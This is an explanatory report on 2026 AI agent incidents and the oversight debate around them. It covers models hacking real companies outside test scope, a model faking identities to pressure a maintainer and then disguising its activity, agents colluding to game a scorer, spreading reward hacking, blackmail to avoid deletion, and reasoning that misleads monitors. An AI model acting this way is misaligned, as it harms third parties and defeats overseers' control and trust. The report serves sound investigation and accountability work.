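Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

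Anthropic reached this view partly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time.

Anthropic then reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned that possibility more often, with the share of reruns rising from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, as before. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, doubt about that belief should have made it more cautious. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original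 plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

Further evidence that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7, since the model already accepted this. But when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model did anything to the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 had attacked real companies, but clearer rules about permission would probably have prevented more of the harm from Opus 4.7 than from Mythos 5.

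Reruns can also show that good behaviour was lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack without prompting, which Anthropic had called the behaviour it most wanted to see. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later in some of the other reruns. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic also warned in July that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

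Having no way to quit also mattered. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

### How common the behaviour is

In its first disclosure, Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic later built a simulated hacking test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

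Both figures for the company's models can be correct. Most of the 141,006 runs probably did not have both a task the model could not finish and an open route to the internet. The 82% figure is for Mythos 5 in a situation designed to provoke bad behaviour, with an automated auditor trying to draw it out. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

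The tendency also appears outside hacking. Anthropic gave its models ordinary engineering tasks that they could not finish without crossing a boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but its own chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The number of known incidents depends on how people look for them. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 case, which the company found while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This makes it less likely that many similar break-ins went unnoticed, but the search relied on Claude to review the transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

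A model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor that reviews its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A search by such a monitor would therefore be most likely to miss cases in which a model's reasoning had led it to excuse its own actions.

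Of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from recent Anthropic system cards. METR could include only cases that someone had described in enough detail, so this share does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave most. METR also warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or caught.

### The UK, Meta and Google cases

In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and disabling some safety filters. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its security team noticed the activity on 28 July because of unusual data transfers.

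According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. If the 122 runs were split equally among the models, each had about 17, and Mythos 5 overstepped in roughly half of its runs, which would be a strong tendency under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's one run in 17 is weak evidence of how often it oversteps, because a true rate of 1% or 25% could easily produce that result.

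In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of an open-source software project, created fake identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI considered this its clearest example of a model behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically asked to. In the 2023 GPT-4 case, by contrast, evaluators had given the model its false name.

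The test's design probably contributed. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI named five possible factors, including that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. But impossible tasks cannot explain all of the behaviour, because some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. A belief that everything was simulated cannot explain all of it either, because one agent continued after realising that it was on the "real GitHub", a code-sharing site, as Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* noted.

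Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a security flaw at another company. Google confirmed a similar case. These cases are evidence that models from several developers can break into real companies' systems. Comparing how readily they do so would require knowing the number of runs and the instructions in each test.

Experts quoted by Scientific American disagreed about what the incidents have in common. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the human decisions behind them: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. He thought that because this recurred across developers, it suggested a problem that is hard to fix, not a quirk of one company's training.

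Mitchell's point explains why the agents were hacking, but not why some of them kept going after signs that they had left the exercise. Hobbhahn's inference is reasonable, but the similar behaviour could come from similarities between the tests as well as between the models. The tests all gave hacking tasks to capable models and, according to Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, nobody was monitoring them properly.

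### The dispute over the Hugging Face attack

Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, considers it a major warning. Six months earlier, in a typical public example of cheating, one agent edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on ways to defeat a scorer. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover that starts inside an AI company.

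She argued that if agents became more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive by the same amount again, they might try hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside the company. She expected agents to be able to establish one within six months, though not to take over by then. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and she doubted that a later, more careful group would give such a clear warning.

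*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS, also called the attack a clear warning. It contrasted the attack with an earlier case in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a test environment after a simulated user told it to, but did not attack any third party.

Others put more weight on the setup. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote that the attack was more a story about containment than about an attacker, and he repeated this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Some readers of the investigation blamed the test, in which perhaps a third of the tasks had no permitted solution. An agent given one of these tasks could succeed only by cheating, and the instructions had already prepared it to hack.

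Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were inclined to do, so the containment failure explains the damage better than it explains the agents' behaviour. The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not fully why agents that recognised the attack as out of scope still joined it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating such cases, classes a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. By this standard, the agents that recognised the attack was out of scope were misaligned, even if the setup strongly encouraged the attack. The attack can therefore be both a warning about the models and a result of bad test design.

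The two sides make different predictions. If impossible tasks were the main cause, the same models should almost never attack outsiders when their tasks are solvable or when they can report that a task is broken. If the models have a broader tendency to overstep, they should also overstep in other kinds of work. Researchers could test these predictions by rerunning the models and changing one condition at a time.

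Anthropic tried something close to this with its own models, using a simplified simulation of the attack with an impossible task, a weakly protected route to the internet and notes from other agents. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tests did so in 38% of runs. In this simulation, the setup led to attacks only when combined with that training. OpenAI's models might react differently, and the production models may have behaved well because the simulation was unrealistic.

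Researchers running similar experiments have often found less alarming explanations. The post on warning shots lists ten cases, including one in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The remaining 18% still needs explaining, but most of the original rate depended on that instruction.

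### What METR wants from an investigation

One week after OpenAI first disclosed the attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which called for independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to establish what happened and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Investigators should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

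The table compares the access METR asked for with the evidence in the outside investigation at OpenAI and in Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

| Access or experiment | What it helps to establish | Outside investigation at OpenAI | Anthropic's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models again | Whether the behaviour recurs, and when | No access to the main model | Reran three of the four incidents |
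| Complete transcripts or test environments | What the agents did and how their reasoning developed | Most of the relevant transcripts from one week | Full transcripts |
| Staff interviews | How the test worked and which safeguards were active | Nine OpenAI researchers | Anthropic's staff did the work |
| Searches of training data | Whether similar behaviour occurred in training | None | Yes |
| Removal experiments, which leave out part of the training data | Whether that part caused the behaviour | None | A related experiment that added training tasks |

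The model that carried out most of the attack has been deactivated, so outsiders cannot test the competing explanations on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part. Even with access to a model, researchers need saved transcripts and copies of the files the agent was using before they can rerun an incident exactly. If the agent interacted with live websites, they may have to simulate the sites' responses.

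Searching training data may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts at training tasks early in training and 2.0% late. The rate did not rise, so training did not seem to be directly rewarding the behaviour, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

The experiment with added tasks was more informative. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It left them out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because its staff found the model more usable without them. Anthropic later trained a copy of the model from midway through training on a broader set of such tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving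 the tasks out a mistake. The result supports the view that their absence contributed to the PyPI incident, but one comparison between two training runs cannot show how much.

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that shorter ones could establish basic facts sooner. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

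### A controlled test of how cheating spreads

An incident at Google DeepMind illustrates why observing an incident may not be enough to identify its cause. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes how 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. The method for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get answers to the other 34 accepted. The timing strongly suggests that agents copied one another, but it does not show how many would have found the flaw alone.

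Sumer Vaid studied this question experimentally in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) by giving agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent violated the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated. This doesn't show that being in a team made agents dishonest, because the file was still empty and they could not have copied anyone.

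Vaid found that one extra sentence in the teams' instructions explained the difference. It said that agents' code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Without this check, the difference would have been wrongly attributed to teamwork.

In other experiments in the study, cheating did spread. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

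These rates cannot be applied directly to the Hugging Face attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually easy to recruit. To measure the board's effect, researchers would have to show it to a random subset of the agents and keep it from the rest.

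## Checking who controlled the evidence and the wording

METR can study unreleased models and internal records only with the developer's permission, and the developer attaches conditions. These conditions affect which questions METR can investigate, what it can publish and sometimes how it words its findings.

### Secrecy and money

A developer typically asks METR to sign a non-disclosure agreement and reviews METR's report before publication. METR also limits what its own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the unreleased model by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets, but few people at METR can then check a colleague's conclusions against the evidence.

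METR takes no payment for its assessments. It also bans donations from employees of the leading AI companies and gifts made at their direction. METR says its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

METR depends on developers much more for access than for money. It accepts free use of their models, but in the Hugging Face investigation this was worth only about 0.6% of the donations METR raised in six months of 2026, so it could have paid for the use itself. It could not have bought the agents' transcripts, or the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI supplied without the hacking filters that had interrupted the analysis.

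### Three reports under different terms

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

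Such a right can mislead the public even if every published report is honest. Suppose METR examines ten models and finds three of them worrying, and developers block two of those three reports. The public then sees eight reports, only one of them worrying. METR's account gives no reason to think that OpenAI blocked anything about GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer with this right could block a report with worse findings.

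For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

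The investigators also edited their report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and METR acknowledged in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction. METR stood by its substantive claims. Readers therefore have more reason to rely on the report's factual findings than on its tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

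In the November assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
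| Developer's control over the text | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the scope and terms | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Effect on the text, according to METR | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone | Fewer direct quotations, some missing details, and edits to emphasis and tone | Most of the best evidence removed |
| What METR could always publish | Anything based only on public information | The general scope and terms | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

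A developer may have more control than it uses. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its argument about misalignment, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it was reviewing their work. Anthropic had less formal control over the November assessment but removed much more from it.

### How to use a redaction summary

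METR now begins many of its reports with a redaction summary, where it states whether the developer removed anything important. In the summary for its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. METR gave a much stronger warning in the November summary.

Even a reassuring summary relies on METR's judgement of what is important. The redactions in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 included details of OpenAI's assurances, which were part of METR's case that the model was not sandbagging. Sato said that the redactions had not affected the report's conclusions, but readers could not judge for themselves how strong that part of the case was.

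For each conclusion in a report, a reader can ask what an outsider could check. METR sometimes makes this easier by separating the two kinds of evidence, as it did in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The table applies the same approach to the three reports.

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats cheating | Whether the public model also cheats on other tests | METR's scoring of runs on its private tasks |
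| GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of the best models | Public benchmark results and the long-term trend | Scores that OpenAI gave METR |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own account of the break-in | The number of agents, which comes from OpenAI's records |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | A small selection of quotations | The investigators' reading of the transcripts, much of it done by GPT-5.6 Sol |
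| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Benchmark scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models and the redacted evidence |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of that acceleration | Very little | METR's judgement of Anthropic's internal evidence |

Readers of the Hugging Face findings have to trust OpenAI as well as METR, because the investigators could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. But the investigators tested whether the collection was complete and published the results, so readers have a reason to trust the collection without seeing it.

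METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic has no comparable support and is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people. METR is willing to disagree with developers, which is some reason to take its opinion seriously. On the same day, METR published its view that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold by July.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trust in an evaluator's judgement is a poor substitute for public evidence, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent rules. If two evaluators saw the same secret evidence and disagreed, the public could not tell which was right.

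### Whether the Hugging Face investigation was independent

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, argued that OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation ruled out a truly independent inquiry. His criticism is strongest on the choice of questions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven questions. These did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, although METR had recommended investigating all three a month earlier. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

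The dates had a reasonable basis. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to the package repository on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But the dates excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not examine whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, since many of the tasks were impossible. But training was out of scope, so the outside report could examine the test as a possible cause and not how OpenAI had built the model. OpenAI covered training in its own report, which the investigators had no mandate to verify.

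METR defended the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI let the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way and gave them material that outsiders could not have obtained without its help. When METR evaluates a model without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek and Qwen, it cannot use the company's private records of how its agents behave.

Wildeford can be right about the inquiry's limits and METR about the value of its findings within those limits. The investigators contradicted parts of OpenAI's account, including its explanation of why the agents attacked, so OpenAI evidently did not use its redaction rights to enforce agreement. But a developer can refuse to invite critical investigators next time, so some critics want laws requiring AI companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

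### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that this access had begun with six METR staff members, who can work inside the company. Anthropic compares their role to that of examiners stationed in a bank. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

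The new arrangement should make METR less dependent on evidence the company selects. Staff with ongoing access have more time to notice gaps like those in OpenAI's first sets of Hugging Face transcripts, and can investigate problems before they become public incidents. Anthropic has also lost its veto, so it can no longer suppress an entire report because it dislikes the conclusion.

Anthropic can still keep evidence from the public. It says it cannot publish information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. METR needs those details to judge how much AI is speeding up research. The November assessment, most of which METR carried out before the new arrangement began, shows how much a company can remove on commercial grounds. If Anthropic interprets "narrow" redactions broadly, outsiders may be able to check little more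 than before, even though METR learns far more.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no a month before Anthropic announced the details. He argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also doubted METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thought that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

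Anthropic's October terms partly resolve the objection about authority, because METR can now publish without the company's approval. But METR still lacks the legal powers of a bank regulator, which can inspect a bank without its consent. The social ties matter most for conclusions that outsiders cannot check. A friendship with someone at Anthropic could influence how a METR researcher interprets ambiguous internal evidence, but would have less effect on a calculation that anyone can repeat with public data.

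### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's commitment on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements define each organisation's scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

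The projects differ in scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will look for this during training, testing and use inside OpenAI, and examine whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

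The projects give outsiders access to stages of development that a test at launch would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. An assessor inside OpenAI in June might have seen the alert about the agents' message board. But an assessor reviewing only the company's alignment tests could easily have missed it, because it came from a hacking test.

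Critics objected mainly that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but agreed that the pilot did not meet the promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found this plausible but worried that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

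Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". For example, if OpenAI withheld the records of a training run from Apollo, this right should allow Apollo to tell readers that its conclusions did not cover that run.
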